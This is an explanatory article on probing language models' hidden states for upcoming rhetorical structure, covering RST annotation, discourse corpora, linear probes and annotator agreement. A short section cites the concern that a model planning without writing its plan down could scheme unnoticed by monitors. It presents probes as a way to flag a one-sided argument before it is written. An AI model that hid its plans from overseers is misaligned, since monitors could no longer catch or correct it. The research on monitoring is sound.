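# Testing language models for discourse plans with annotated rhetorical structure

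## What a discourse plan would be, and how one might look for it

Rhetorical Structure Theory (RST) is a linguistic theory that describes a text as a tree. Short pieces of text join into longer ones until one piece covers the whole text, and each join is labeled with a relation such as evidence, cause or contrast. Since the 1980s, linguists have produced such trees, or similar analyses, for thousands of documents.

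A large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, writes a text one small piece at a time, yet its arguments are often well organised. The output alone does not show whether that organisation existed in advance or emerged sentence by sentence. The annotated trees might help to check this. If the numbers inside a model, recorded partway through a text, could predict the tree for the part not yet written, that would be a first sign that the model represents the structure before writing it.

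RST suits this use because its founders had text-generating programs in mind. Mann, in *Discourse Structures for Text Generation* (1984), introduced it on the ground that such programs need a theory of text organization to build on. Mann, Matthiessen and Thompson (1989), in *Rhetorical Structure Theory and Text Analysis*, recalled the original aim as a basis for "computer programs with some of the capabilities of authors". The obvious design for such a program is to choose the tree first and then the words. Nobody designed a tree-choosing stage into today's language models, but training may or may not have produced something with the same function.

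### A short argument and its tree

Take a text of four statements:

1. The city should close the old bridge.
2. Its supports are cracked.
3. An inspection found this in May.
4. Traffic can use the new tunnel.

Each statement is an elementary discourse unit (EDU), the smallest piece in an RST analysis, usually a clause or a simple sentence. A span is any stretch that the analysis treats as one piece, from a single EDU to the whole text. Dividing a text into EDUs requires some decisions. Under *Annotation Guidelines for Rhetorical Structure* (Stede, Taboada and Das, 2017), for example, a clause that is the object of a verb like "say" is not a separate EDU. If the text read "Inspectors say its supports are cracked", that would be one EDU.

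A discourse relation is the labelled link between two spans. RST has about 25 of them, and in most, one span (the nucleus) matters more to the writer's purpose and the other (the satellite) supports it. The definitions mostly concern the effect the writer wants to have on the reader. In Stede and colleagues' definition of Evidence, the nucleus is a claim that the reader might not accept, the satellite is something the reader probably will accept (usually a plain fact), and understanding the satellite makes the nucleus easier to believe. Cause, by contrast, links an event to what brought it about, whether or not the reader needs convincing, as in "The supports cracked because a barge hit them."

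Annotators build the tree for the bridge text from the bottom up. Unit 3 is Evidence for unit 2, since a reader who doubts the cracks may trust an inspection. The two form a span, 2–3, with unit 2 as its nucleus. That span and unit 4 both give reasons, in the everyday sense, for unit 1. When several units or spans support one claim, annotators following the guidelines first join them in a List, a relation whose members are all nuclei. So span 2–3 and unit 4 form a List, 2–4, and the whole List is the satellite of unit 1, again by Evidence. The resulting tree covers the text with four leaves and three joins. No unit has two parents, and no lines cross.

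Following only nuclei from the top of this tree leads to unit 1, which is therefore the point of the text. The computational linguist Daniel Marcu added a principle, adopted by Stede and colleagues, that a relation between two large spans should also hold between their nuclei. It does here, because the cracked supports and the tunnel are both reasons to close the bridge. Paraphrasing the more central units gives a summary that omits only the inspection: "Since its supports are cracked and traffic can use the new tunnel, the city should close the old bridge."

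Another annotator could label the same text differently. If its readers are councillors with the power to close the bridge, unit 1 is an action for the reader to perform, and the guidelines offer the label Motivation for that case. If the supporting statements look more like opinion than fact, Reason fits better than Evidence. The RST site's *Relation Definitions* qualifies every element of every definition with the caveat that it is plausible to the analyst that it was plausible to the author. Stede and colleagues call an RST analysis "the reconstruction of the author's plan from the perspective of the reader", and they accept that two readers may produce different but equally legitimate trees.

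That phrase makes RST look promising here, but it can also mislead, because the plan it refers to is one that a reader infers from the finished text. A reader can infer a plan just as well from text that a machine wrote, and would draw the same tree over the bridge text whether the program had both reasons ready at unit 1 or came up with each as it went. The tree describes a structure to test for, but it is not itself evidence that a plan existed.

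### What there is to read inside a model

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers, which work on tokens (words or fragments of words). *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that the model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, and that the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. To write, the program draws one token from the distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

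Each token begins as a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector in two steps. An attention step brings in information from the vectors at this and earlier positions, and a feed-forward step transforms the result. The vector at position *i* after layer *ℓ* is a hidden state, **h**<sub>*ℓ,i*</sub>. The model turns the last layer's hidden state at the last position into scores for the next token.

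Information in such a model flows only forwards. The state at the full stop after "The city should close the old bridge" depends only on that sentence and whatever came before it, such as a user's request. States at later positions can draw on it through attention, so if it contains anything about the reasons to come, the model can use that information when writing them.

None of this requires an outline. In one sense the model does have a forecast at the end of unit 1, because its next-token probabilities determine how likely a reason is to follow. That likelihood is the sum of the probabilities of all continuations that begin with a reason. But no single state need contain the sum. It could remain implicit in the procedure, just as the rules of a board game determine the chances of a win even if nobody has calculated them. The question is therefore whether the model's state at the end of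 unit 1 shows that reasons will follow.

The usual instrument for such a question is a linear probe, a small classifier that takes a hidden state and outputs a probability for each of several labels. In the form that Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, use to study rhyme, it is

$$\hat{\mathbf{p}} = \mathrm{softmax}(W\mathbf{h}_{\ell,i} + \mathbf{b})$$

where *W* is a table of weights with one row per label, **b** holds one offset per label, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to one. For the bridge question two labels would do: "support comes next" and "something else comes next". An experimenter would collect many annotated texts, cut each one after a claim, run the model on the part before the cut and save the state at the last token. The tree supplies the right label. Training adjusts *W* and **b** until the probe gives the right labels high probability,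 and leaves the model itself alone. As *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) puts the set-up for its own yes-or-no questions, the probe reads the activation at the very position from which the model produces its next token, possibly at an earlier layer, and touches nothing else.

The score is the probe's accuracy, or a similar measure, on texts it did not see in training. It means little on its own. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. If support follows 80 per cent of the claims in a collection, a probe that always outputs "support" scores 80. A flexible probe can also memorise its training examples. Belinkov reviews one remedy, proposed by John Hewitt and Percy Liang, which is to train the same kind of probe on randomised labels and compare its score with the original.

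Probes for upcoming relations also need to be compared with a text-only baseline, a predictor that gets the same preceding text but not the model's hidden states. The word "should" in unit 1 strongly suggests that a justification will follow, so a probe could do well just by detecting that word. More generally, a hidden state is a fixed function of the text before it, so it cannot contain more information about the next relation than that text does, and a good enough text-only predictor could match any probe. A probe that beats a reasonable text-only predictor can still show that the model has put the information into a form that is easier to read off. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separates three questions about stories: whether a probe can predict a coming event, whether it does better than predictors that see only the text, and whether altering the state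 along the probe's direction alters the story.

### Recognition, anticipation and plan

Suppose the model has read units 1 and 2, and a probe on its states outputs Evidence. This is recognition, because the model has already read both spans whose relation the probe identifies. *Discourse Probing of Pretrained Language Models* (Koto, Lau and Baldwin, 2021) uses tasks of this kind, in which a classifier receives representations of two linked spans and has to name the relation or say which span is the nucleus. A model could do very well on these tasks even if its state at unit 1 held no information about what comes next.

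Anticipation means predicting the relation from a state that the model computed before the later span began. Whether a probe tests this depends on where the text is cut. In "The city should close the old bridge because", the connective "because", a word that signals a relation, already reveals the answer, and a colon after "bridge" might reveal nearly as much. Jung and colleagues guard against such leaks by discarding any cut point that already contains text from after the event. Even with a clean cut, the model uses the state at the end of unit 1 to predict the next token. If that token is going to be "Because", a probe for coming support may be detecting that one word and no structure at all.

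For that reason, the horizon (the distance to the predicted item) matters. At unit 1, one could ask whether support comes next, whether it will consist of two reasons, whether the first reason will get its own backing, or whether the tunnel will come up. One can also ask about larger spans in RST, because Mann and colleagues assume that the same set of relations applies to spans of every size, from a pair of clauses to the body of an article. Predicting Evidence three paragraphs ahead is more informative than predicting it in the next clause.

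It also matters whose continuation the probe has to predict, because a plan concerns what the model itself will write. If a journalist wrote the bridge text, the label records what the journalist did next, and a model may predict that well without being disposed to write it. Treebanks, the collections of annotated texts, supply labels of this kind. If the model instead continues from unit 1 by itself, the label has to describe the model's own text.

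Some researchers would count anticipation alone as planning. In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) say a model is planning at a given scale if content at that scale can be decoded from its activations before it appears in the text. This definition is easy to test and does not specify a mechanism. They acknowledge that a powerful probe may infer a plan that is not there, and that a failed probe does not rule one out.

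Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, consider this definition too broad. A probe could predict the output of a model that always prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on many tokens ahead, but nobody would want to call that planning. A model that follows every "should" with a reason, because newspapers do, might be a similar case. Hanna and Ameisen instead require the model to represent a later word or concept internally, more than one token ahead, and that representation must cause the model to produce the word or concept. The same representation must also cause the model to write earlier text that fits it, such as "an" before "accountant". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) similarly requires that weakening the representation of the future word should change what the model writes before reaching it.

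These definitions are about single words or concepts, so they have to be extended somewhat to cover an argument. A discourse plan is information in the model's state about upcoming structure that also shapes what the model then writes. In the bridge text, the adjective "old" in unit 1 might be a trace of one, if it is there because a "new" tunnel is coming. A clearer case is the same argument in reverse, with the cracked supports, the inspection and the tunnel coming before the claim that the city should close the bridge. The relations and the nucleus are unchanged, but the model has to choose its reasons before stating the claim they support. If the conclusion is already in the model's state and influences that choice, the case closely fits Hanna and Ameisen's second condition.

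To find out whether a state has such effects, one has to change it. In activation patching, the experimenter replaces a hidden state in one run of the model with the state from another run and observes how the output changes. Suppose the model follows unit 1 with reasons in one context, and in another with a concession, such as that many residents depend on the bridge. The experimenter puts the end-of-unit state from the second run into the first. If the model now concedes instead of giving reasons, the state affects the output, but one would still need to check that the swap changed the relation and not just the opening word or the topic. Ma and Rui make a similar distinction for rhymes. They call a representation "planning-compatible" if a probe can decode the coming rhyme from it markedly better than at other positions, and they call a site "causally active" only if a swap there redirects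 the rhyme. A state can be planning-compatible without being causally active. It may be a by-product of predicting the next token, a possibility that *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) contrasts with deliberate preparation for later tokens.

### Why the answer matters

Hanna and Ameisen argue that planning matters for safety because a model that plans without writing its plan down could scheme unnoticed by the people or programs monitoring its output. Pochinkov and colleagues likewise present their decoding work as groundwork for better monitoring. Detecting the shape of an argument is a more modest goal than detecting a scheme, but a monitor would want that information early too. For example, a model advising a city council might be about to build a one-sided case for closing the bridge. If its state at unit 1 shows that two supports and no concession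 are coming, a monitor could flag the answer before the council reads any of it.

Anticipation would be enough for that, even if the model didn't use the information. Correction also requires the later text to depend on the state being edited. Otherwise, editing the model's state at unit 1 to make it weigh the residents' objections would change what the probe reads but not the argument. If the model settles the shape of its argument only as each sentence begins, there would be nothing at unit 1 to read or edit, and the monitor would have to wait for the text.

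## What the annotation schemes record

Researchers can train a probe to predict the relations, span lengths and central unit of an RST tree like the one for the bridge text. Three other annotation schemes are also relevant, and the probe's task would be different for each.

### Trees over whole documents

The best-known RST collection is the RST Discourse Treebank (RST-DT), which contains 385 *Wall Street Journal* articles with an average of about 57 EDUs each. Its label set is unusually fine-grained. *eRST* (Zeldes, Aoyama and colleagues, 2024) counts 78 relations in RST-DT, including subtypes and variants that differ only in which span is the nucleus. *Bridging Discourse Treebanks with a Unified Rhetorical Structure Parser* (Chistova, 2025) counts 56 and notes that researchers usually reduce them to 18 classes.

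The top join in each tree connects the largest spans in the article, so RST-DT could in principle test prediction over hundreds of words. But it has only 385 articles, and therefore only 385 such joins. Chistova considers even the larger treebanks too small for a parser (a program that builds such trees automatically) to learn the global structure of documents robustly, though large enough for local relations. A probe would have the same problem, because the longest prediction distances have the fewest examples.

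Many labels lower in the trees have little to do with planning. RST-DT includes Attribution, which links "Kim said" to whatever Kim said, and Same-unit, a bookkeeping label that reconnects the two halves of an interrupted EDU. Once a model has written "Kim said", grammar alone makes the next unit predictable. Leaving such labels out of the score would make for a better test of planning.

Two collections from Potsdam suit the study of arguments better. The Potsdam Commentary Corpus consists of 176 German newspaper commentaries, typically eight to ten sentences long. Das, Taboada and Stede, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Disagreement*, explain that its guidelines stay close to the original version of RST, with 31 relations and no Attribution. The bridge analysis followed an English version of these guidelines, which separate Cause from Evidence and Reason. This distinction is essential for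 finding out whether a model is about to argue for something or merely explain how it happened. The other collection has 87 English-language speeches from the UN Security Council, where speakers also have positions to defend.

### Local relations and dialogue graphs

The Penn Discourse Treebank (PDTB) records individual relations between stretches of text without joining them into a tree. Its annotators start from connectives. For each one, they mark the two stretches of text it links, keeping both as short as the relation permits, and record the sense of the link. Where two neighbouring sentences have no connective between them, the annotators try to insert one. Zeldes and colleagues give an example from a news story in which a company, Inco, raises a bid in one sentence and raises it again "on a single day" in the next. Because "then" fits between the sentences, the annotators recorded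 an implicit relation in which the first event precedes the second.

This gives a probe a short-range target: the sense of the relation between the current sentence and the next. The PDTB has plenty of examples, with nearly 48,000 relations in 2,162 *Wall Street Journal* articles. The implicit relations are especially useful because a probe can't be detecting an upcoming connective instead of the relation. But PDTB annotators do not mark how larger sections fit together or which span is central, so a model could anticipate every PDTB relation one sentence ahead without having an outline of the argument.

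Segmented Discourse Representation Theory (SDRT) represents a whole document as a graph, in which lines may cross and several relations may link the same two units. In "John bought an apartment. But he rented it", the renting continues the story and contrasts with the buying, so an SDRT analysis contains both Narration and Contrast. SDRT has no equivalent of RST's nucleus.

Researchers have often used SDRT to annotate conversation. The STAC corpus contains chat between players of an online game, and a larger corpus contains dialogues from Minecraft. Their SDRT graphs could supply the earlier turn that the next turn will respond to as a prediction target, which a commentary cannot. But the next turn often belongs to another speaker, so a model that anticipates an answer after a question may only be forecasting that speaker, not planning its own text. These corpora are therefore useful for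 studying discourse plans where the same speaker continues.

### Trees with signals

Enhanced Rhetorical Structure Theory (eRST), which Zeldes and colleagues developed, keeps the RST tree and adds secondary relations that the tree cannot represent, along with the signals that mark each relation in the text.

In eRST, annotators build the tree first and then look for connectives that none of its relations account for. One unit in RST-DT contains both "but" and "then", while its tree has only the temporal relation that goes with "then". An eRST annotator can add a secondary Concession relation for "but". Secondary relations require a clear signal like this because annotators already find it hard to agree on the primary ones. Secondary relations make up only 3.4 per cent of all relations in the main eRST corpus, but more than 10 per cent of its concessions and 14 per cent of its results. Scoring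 a probe against the trees alone would therefore sometimes count a correctly predicted concession as a mistake.

The signals may be even more useful for a test. They include connectives, punctuation, tense and repeated words, among other things. In one example from Zeldes and colleagues, the sentence "Two reasons" is followed by a passage that begins with "First". A probe that predicts two reasons after reading "Two reasons" has found only what any reader could see in the text. Most eRST signals are attached to particular words, so an experimenter can discard cut points where the signal has already appeared. The experimenter can also compare relations that open with a connective to those with no apparent signal.

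A relation without a listed signal could still be easy to guess from the wording. Zeldes and colleagues found signals for 63 per cent of relations, whereas an earlier project on RST-DT found them for nearly 93 per cent, apparently mostly because it accepted a much wider range of related words as signals. Many of the eRST signals also come from scripts that started with the relation label and searched for words that fitted it.

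The main eRST corpus is the Georgetown University Multilayer corpus (GUM), which students annotate as part of their coursework. In *GUM Corpus V12*, Zeldes (2026) announced a version with 301 documents from 24 genres, including essays, courtroom transcripts, podcasts and fiction. Eight of the genres, including poetry and threat letters, are used only for testing. With this variety, an experimenter could test whether a probe trained on news also works on essays. GUM has also had a PDTB-style layer since version 10 (Corpling Lab, *What's new in GUM?*, 2025), so an experimenter can set both a local and a hierarchical target on the same document. However, discourse relations don't record what happens in a story, and tests on fiction have used event labels instead.

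The table compares the main corpora. All sizes except GUM's come from *The DISRPT 2025 Shared Task on Elementary Discourse Unit Segmentation, Connective Detection* (Braud, Zeldes and colleagues, 2025).

| Corpus | Scheme | Texts | Tokens | Relation labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RST-DT | RST | 385 news articles | 209,000 | 78, usually reduced to 18 |
| Potsdam Commentary Corpus | RST | 176 German commentaries | 33,000 | 31 |
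| UN Security Council speeches | RST | 87 speeches | 62,000 | 28, with rare ones merged |
| GUM, version 12 | eRST, with a PDTB-style layer | 301 documents, 24 genres | 291,000 | 32 in the eRST layer |
| PDTB | PDTB | 2,162 news articles | 1,173,000 | a hierarchy of senses |
| STAC | SDRT | 1,101 chat documents | 52,000 | 11 after merging |
| Minecraft dialogues | SDRT | 440 dialogues | 231,000 | 10 after merging |

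### Merging the labels

No corpus in the table is at once large, varied and argumentative, which is a reason to pool them. DISRPT, a benchmark for programs that analyse discourse, puts many such corpora into one file format. Its 2025 edition has 39 datasets in 16 languages. The corpora still use different labels, though, and Braud and colleagues found 306 of them in the 2023 data, with almost no overlap between schemes.

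Two groups have since reduced them to different sets of 17 classes. Eichin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing LLMs for Multilingual Discourse Generalization Through a Unified Label Set*, based theirs on the 2023 edition so that they could train probes on many languages at once. They combined Contrast and Concession into a class called Adversative, and lists and alternatives into one called Structuring. Braud and colleagues made a new set for the 2025 edition that keeps all four separate. A score on "17 discourse relations" therefore means little unless the reader knows which set was used.

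Evidence shows what merging loses. Braud and colleagues map it to a class called Explanation, along with Justify and Motivation. The two trees for the bridge text then have Explanation in the same place, so the choice between Evidence and Motivation disappears. The class also includes SDRT's Explanation, which covers pairs such as "Max fell. John pushed him", where one event explains another and nobody is arguing. A probe could therefore do well on Explanation by detecting that causes are about to come up, even if the model's state held no information about whether the writer was going to defend a claim. Eichin and colleagues' own Explanation class is similarly broad, defined to cover reasons, explanations and justifications.

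Chistova writes that when two schemes have no equivalent labels, researchers often match labels with similar names, which makes the result less reliable. Braud and colleagues had five discourse experts discuss their mapping of labels, and they concede that it is "not completely satisfying".

Some merging of labels may still be unavoidable. The Potsdam Commentary Corpus has fewer than 2,700 relations in the DISRPT files to divide among 31 labels. The files keep each relation's original name and direction, so an experimenter can train a probe on the merged classes and then check whether it does equally well on Evidence, Motivation and plain causal explanation. Pooling corpora requires some care because RST-DT and the PDTB share articles. Braud and colleagues had to change the PDTB's training and test sets so that no system would train on an article in one corpus and be tested on it in the other.

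### When the tree was the plan

Some early text generators used an RST structure as a plan. *A Problem for RST* (Moore and Pollack, 1992) mentions several systems from the preceding years that used RST relations to organise multi-sentence texts, including Eduard Hovy's and one by Johanna Moore and Cécile Paris.

The definitions suit this purpose because each pairs an effect on the reader with the conditions for achieving it. An annotator infers the effect from the text, but a generator can start with the effect and look for text that achieves it. Suppose its goal is for the reader to believe that the city should close the bridge. Evidence increases the reader's belief, so the program selects that relation, searches its database for a fact the reader will accept, and finds the cracked supports. If the reader might doubt that the supports are cracked, convincing the reader of this becomes a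 new goal, and the program applies Evidence again and finds the inspection. A relation used this way is a planning operator, a step that a program can choose because it serves a goal and that may create further goals.

Anyone who inspected such a program partway through could have seen the structure of the text to come, but that structure left out part of the plan. Moore and Paris found that an RST tree did not contain enough information for their system to answer follow-up questions. To clarify or defend a sentence, the system needed a record of the sentence's intended effect, and the relation labels did not always determine that effect.

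### One text, two structures

Moore and Pollack traced the problem to the assumption that one relation between two neighbouring spans is primary. In their view, such spans are related on two levels at once. Informational relations hold between things the text describes, as when one event causes another. Intentional relations hold between parts of the speaker's plan to change what the hearer believes or does. RST has labels for both, which it calls "subject matter" and "presentational" relations, but an annotator has to choose between them.

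Moore and Pollack's first example is "George Bush supports big business. He's sure to veto House Bill 1711." Bush's sympathies would cause the veto, so the relation is Volitional Cause. The speaker also mentions them to make the prediction more believable, so the relation is also Evidence. Mann and Thompson had anticipated cases where two definitions fit and advised the analyst to go by the speaker's purpose. Moore and Pollack object that all discourse ultimately aims to change something in the hearer's mind, so this advice, taken seriously, would leave only presentational labels in the tree.

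They also argue that understanding can start from either level. A hearer who knows that the bill puts environmental controls on manufacturers sees why Bush would oppose it, and infers that the speaker is offering evidence. Another hearer may know nothing about the bill but has just denied that Bush will veto anything before the election. This hearer expects an argument, takes the first sentence to be that argument, and infers that the bill must be bad for business.

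In the Bush example only the label is in doubt. Another of their examples, slightly reworded here, changes the tree:

- (a) Come home by five.
- (b) Then we can get to the hardware store before it shuts.
- (c) That way we can finish the bookshelves tonight.

Suppose the speaker is planning a surprise party and only wants the hearer home early. Then (c) motivates (b), the two together motivate (a), and (a) is the nucleus of the whole text. If the text is read as a description of events, however, coming home is a condition for reaching the store, and both are conditions for finishing the shelves, so (c) is the nucleus. The grouping also changes, from a + (b + c) to (a + b) + c. Hovy had proposed adding a field for results to each relation's definition, which might have held a second label but could not have represented the second grouping.

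A speaker who cared only about the bookshelves could say exactly the same three sentences. The two speakers would respond differently if the hearer replied that the trip was unnecessary because Jane had lent them a saw. The shelf-builder could then say "see you at the usual time", but the party-planner would need a new reason for the hearer to come home early. In Moore and Pollack's version, she warns of a storm. How the speaker would respond to a change in circumstances depends on her plan, which can't be determined from the three sentences alone.

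Marcu (2000) discusses a text that allows five valid trees if the analyst ignores the writer's intentions. An annotator who chooses one tree for such a text is in effect guessing what the writer intended.

According to Ignatev, Paperno and Poesio's *Annotator disagreement in RST annotation schemes*, Sanders and Spooren argued in 1999, and Stede in 2008, that recording two levels would usually be redundant, because the relations involved are typically either purely informational or purely intentional. The bridge text gives this view some support. No causal relation competes with Evidence there, because the inspection is evidence of the cracks but did not cause them. Stede, who had worked on the Potsdam corpus, attributed many ambiguities to vague definitions and to competing relations that differ in how much text they cover. He proposed resolving them by annotating several aspects of a text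 separately, including its themes and what its expressions refer to.

Sanders, Spooren and Stede may well be right about most relations in most texts. Their reply is weaker for persuasive text, where a cause often doubles as an argument, and neither it nor eRST solves the problem of the hardware store. An annotator using eRST cannot add a second relation to the Bush example, because the example has no connective to license one, and each eRST tree still has a single arrangement of nuclei. Das and colleagues observe that the field never really resolved these questions. Once RST-DT was available, researchers turned to building parsers.

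For a test of language models, the unresolved part matters most when the model has a purpose that its text does not state. For example, a model instructed to get the hearer home by five for a party, without mentioning the party, might write the three sentences above. An annotator who saw only those sentences could reasonably mark the bookshelves as the main point. If a probe on the model's state identified coming home as the main point, it would score lower against the annotated tree even though it was right about the plan.

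## How far annotators agree

Even when a text has no hidden purpose, two trained annotators often draw different trees for it. Anyone who scores a probe against one annotator's tree therefore needs to know how often a second annotator would agree with it. If two annotators choose the same relation 70 per cent of the time, a probe that scores 65 per cent does nearly as well as a second annotator would.

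### Correcting for chance

The simplest measure of inter-annotator agreement is the percentage of items that two annotators label alike. It flatters them when one label is common, just as accuracy flatters a probe that always outputs "support". The usual correction is the kappa coefficient,

$$\kappa = \frac{P(A) - P(E)}{1 - P(E)}$$

where *P*(*A*) is the observed rate of agreement and *P*(*E*) is the rate that chance would produce if each annotator handed out labels at random in his or her usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

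In *Evaluating discourse annotation*, Hoek and Scholman show how much kappa's correction for chance depends on how often annotators use each class. In their examples, two annotators sort 120 relations into two classes and agree on 100 of them, or 83 per cent. If they use both classes about equally often, chance agreement is 50 per cent and kappa is .67. If they use one class about three times as often as the other, chance agreement rises to 62 per cent and kappa falls to .56. If each annotator uses one class only about ten times, and never for the same relation, kappa is −.09, which means slightly less agreement than expected by chance.

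Some discourse relations are much more common than others, so kappas from different corpora are hard to compare. Computational linguists often take .67 as the lowest acceptable value, and some require .8, but these thresholds have no theoretical basis. Hoek and Scholman also note that annotators tend to agree more on relations marked by a connective. Labels are therefore less certain for implicit relations, which are very useful for testing anticipation.

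### Comparing whole trees

Kappa assumes that both annotators label the same items. In RST, each annotator also chooses the items by deciding which spans to join, so a relation in one tree may have no counterpart in the other. Marcu, Amorrortu and Romera avoided this problem in *Experiments in Constructing a Corpus of Discourse Trees* (1999) by listing every possible span of a text, which gives *n*(*n* + 1)/2 spans for a text of *n* units. To compare nuclearity, they labelled each span as nucleus, satellite or, if the tree did not contain it, none.

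The bridge text has ten possible spans. An annotator who follows the Potsdam guidelines joins the cracked supports (2–3) and the tunnel (4) in a List, then attaches the List as Evidence for closing the bridge (1). A colleague might instead attach 2–3 to 1 as Evidence, then attach 4 to the resulting span, 1–3, also as Evidence. Both understand the argument in the same way, but they label four of the ten spans differently. Spans 2–3 and 4 change from nuclei to satellites, 2–4 disappears, and 1–3 appears. Agreement is 60 per cent, chance agreement is about 35 per cent, and kappa is only .38.

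Kappa may overstate agreement on long texts. An article of 57 EDUs, the average in RST-DT, has 1,653 possible spans, and a binary tree contains only 113 of them. Most of the agreement therefore concerns spans that neither annotator used. Marcu and colleagues suspected that this could inflate kappa despite the correction for chance. They also pointed out that the decisions in a tree are not independent, since a disagreement about a large span forces disagreements about smaller spans within it. They could not say whether the combined effect would raise or lower kappa.

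The three annotators trained together on ten texts and then annotated 90 more, a mix of news stories about changes in company management, newspaper editorials and scientific articles. Carlson, Marcu and Okurowski later used the same measure for RST-DT in *Building a Discourse-Tagged Corpus in the Framework of Rhetorical Structure Theory*. The table gives their kappas and two sets from Das and colleagues. Das and colleagues quote the Dutch figures from an earlier project and produced those in the last row themselves.

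| Texts | Spans | Nuclearity | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| News stories, 1999 | .79 | .74 | .65 |
| Editorials, 1999 | .75 | .69 | .59 |
| Scientific articles, 1999 | .73 | .66 | .54 |
| RST-DT, pair of annotators with the highest agreement | .93 | .88 | .79 |
| RST-DT, pair with the lowest agreement | .78 | .69 | .60 |
| Dutch corpus | .88 | .82 | .57 |
| Seven argumentative texts in English, 2017 | .76 | .42 | .40 |

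In every row, annotators agree best on spans and worst on relations. They agree even more on where EDUs begin and end. When three RST-DT annotators divided five new texts without help, they reached .97 on units and .76 on relations.

Das and colleagues quote figures of .93, .88 and .79 for RST-DT, but these come from the best of six pairs of annotators, on five texts. They also reflect much joint training. In April 2000, three of the annotators had a kappa of only .60 on relations, and it took months of discussion and revised guidelines to bring the pairs among them to between .76 and .79. Marcu and colleagues acknowledged that, in their own study, they could not tell how much of the agreement came from the manual and how much from the understanding they had reached while training.

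The low figures in the last row come from two of the most experienced RST annotators. They are low partly because Das and colleagues left spans that neither annotator had used out of the nuclearity and relation scores. But Das and colleagues also expected argumentative text to be harder, since the analysis depends on what the annotator thinks the writer is trying to do. They report a German study of ten newspaper commentaries in which two well-trained annotators agreed on 24 per cent of relations, and two lightly trained ones on 10 per cent. In five of these commentaries, all six pairs of annotators agreed on at least one Condition, but only one pair agreed on a Reason, and only one on an Antithesis. Five texts are too few to rank the relations reliably, but the result is a concern for a test of discourse plans, where relations like Reason would be especially important.

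The same projects give some idea of how well human readers can anticipate structure. Marcu and colleagues told annotators to attach each unit to the tree as soon as they knew where it went, and logged every step. The three annotators put off the decision in 9, 19 and 37 per cent of operations. According to Carlson and colleagues, anyone who built a tree unit by unit had to anticipate the structure to come, and often could not tell what relation an unseen segment would have. For longer documents, annotators usually built small trees for each sentence first and joined them afterwards. The treebank label for unit 1 is therefore a judgement made with hindsight. A model reading somebody else's text may be unable to make that judgement at unit 1, however good its representation of discourse, though a writer with a plan would be in a better position to do so.

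### What the disagreements are about

A single kappa does not show whether annotators disagree about the argument or only about how to draw it. *RST-Tace* (Wan, Kutschbach and colleagues, 2019) automates a method that separates the two better. For every relation, it records four components: the constituent (the satellite span), the attachment point (the span it is linked to), the nuclearity (which way the link points) and the relation's name. It then looks for the relation's counterpart in the other annotator's tree, mainly by matching the most central unit of each satellite. Both trees must divide the text into the same EDUs.

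Two annotators connect the first three units of the bridge text differently. The first attaches the inspection to the cracked supports (unit 2), then attaches both to the call for closure. The second attaches the cracked supports alone to the call for closure, then attaches the inspection to that pair. RST-Tace compares the two relations because unit 2 is at the centre of a satellite in both trees. The relations have the same name, direction and attachment point, and differ only in the constituent, which is 2–3 for the first annotator and 2 for the second. If whole spans were compared, neither 2–3 nor 1–2 would have a counterpart.

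Agreement scores depend on the measure. In *Discourse Parsing for German with new RST Corpora*, Shahmohammadi and Stede (2024) had two annotators analyse the same 18 commentaries. The usual measure for parsers gave .65 for nuclearity and .44 for relations, while RST-Tace gave .58 and .38. An experimenter comparing a probe with human agreement has to score both the same way.

The largest study of this kind is Hewett and Stede (2025), *Disagreements in analyses of rhetorical text structure*. They ran RST-Tace on 156 texts, each with two trees by trained annotators, and sorted the results by how the trees differed. The upper part of the table gives F1 scores, which are 1 if the two trees match completely on a component and 0 if they don't match at all.

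| | German news and commentaries | UN speeches | *Wall Street Journal* (RST-DT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | 46 | 84 | 26 |
| Nuclearity | .50 | .60 | .56 |
| Relation | .33 | .38 | .37 |
| Constituent | .46 | .55 | .53 |
| Attachment point | .42 | .51 | .49 |
| Perfect match | 26% | 29% | 49% |
| Same units, different relation or nuclearity | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Different extent | 22% | 21% | 15% |
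| Attached to the left by one, to the right by the other | 4% | 3% | 1% |
| No counterpart | 28% | 26% | 14% |

The last row somewhat overstates the disagreement because it counts each annotator's unmatched relations separately, while the other rows count pairs. Even so, fewer than half of the decisions in each collection match perfectly. Most of the perfect matches are low in the tree. In the *Wall Street Journal* texts, these matches cover an average of 5.9 EDUs, compared with 13.6 for relations without a counterpart. A test of long-range prediction therefore needs reliable labels for larger spans, where annotators agree least.

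One of the researchers then examined 480 disagreements as a third annotator. Of the 135 German cases in which the annotators had linked the same units with different relations, 72 were vague, meaning that either relation was a reasonable reading. In 28 cases both relations were correct and important, and in 25 one of the annotations seemed wrong. About 90 of the 165 such cases in the *Wall Street Journal* texts were vague and about 50 contained an apparent mistake, usually a trivial one such as a missing suffix for an embedded unit. Disagreements about the extent of a relation were mostly vague too, and hardly any involved readings that excluded each other. These are the judgements of one person, who looked only at the linked spans when judging relation labels. But they suggest that when a probe's label differs from the treebank's, the probe's label will often be defensible too.

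Hewett and Stede give seven reasons for the disagreements, some of which come from RST and its guidelines. Annotators may attach several satellites one by one or join them in a List first, as in the bridge example. Many pairs of units also satisfy two definitions. Annotators also have to decide whether a statement is fact or opinion, which affects the choice between Evidence, Reason and Cause.

Other disagreements come from what readers know or assume. In a text about raising children, the relation between two passages depended on whether "all families" included single parents. Readers also disagree about which passages are important and how strictly to apply Marcu's principle that a relation between large spans should hold between their nuclei. In one text, an annotator read the last six units as an evaluation of the first seven, while another read only the final unit as an evaluation of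 everything before it. Paragraph breaks and the standard parts of an editorial can suggest one grouping when the topics suggest another. Finally, it can be unclear how much of the text an expression covers. For example, a sentence that follows reported speech may or may not be part of what was reported.

### Habits of individual annotators

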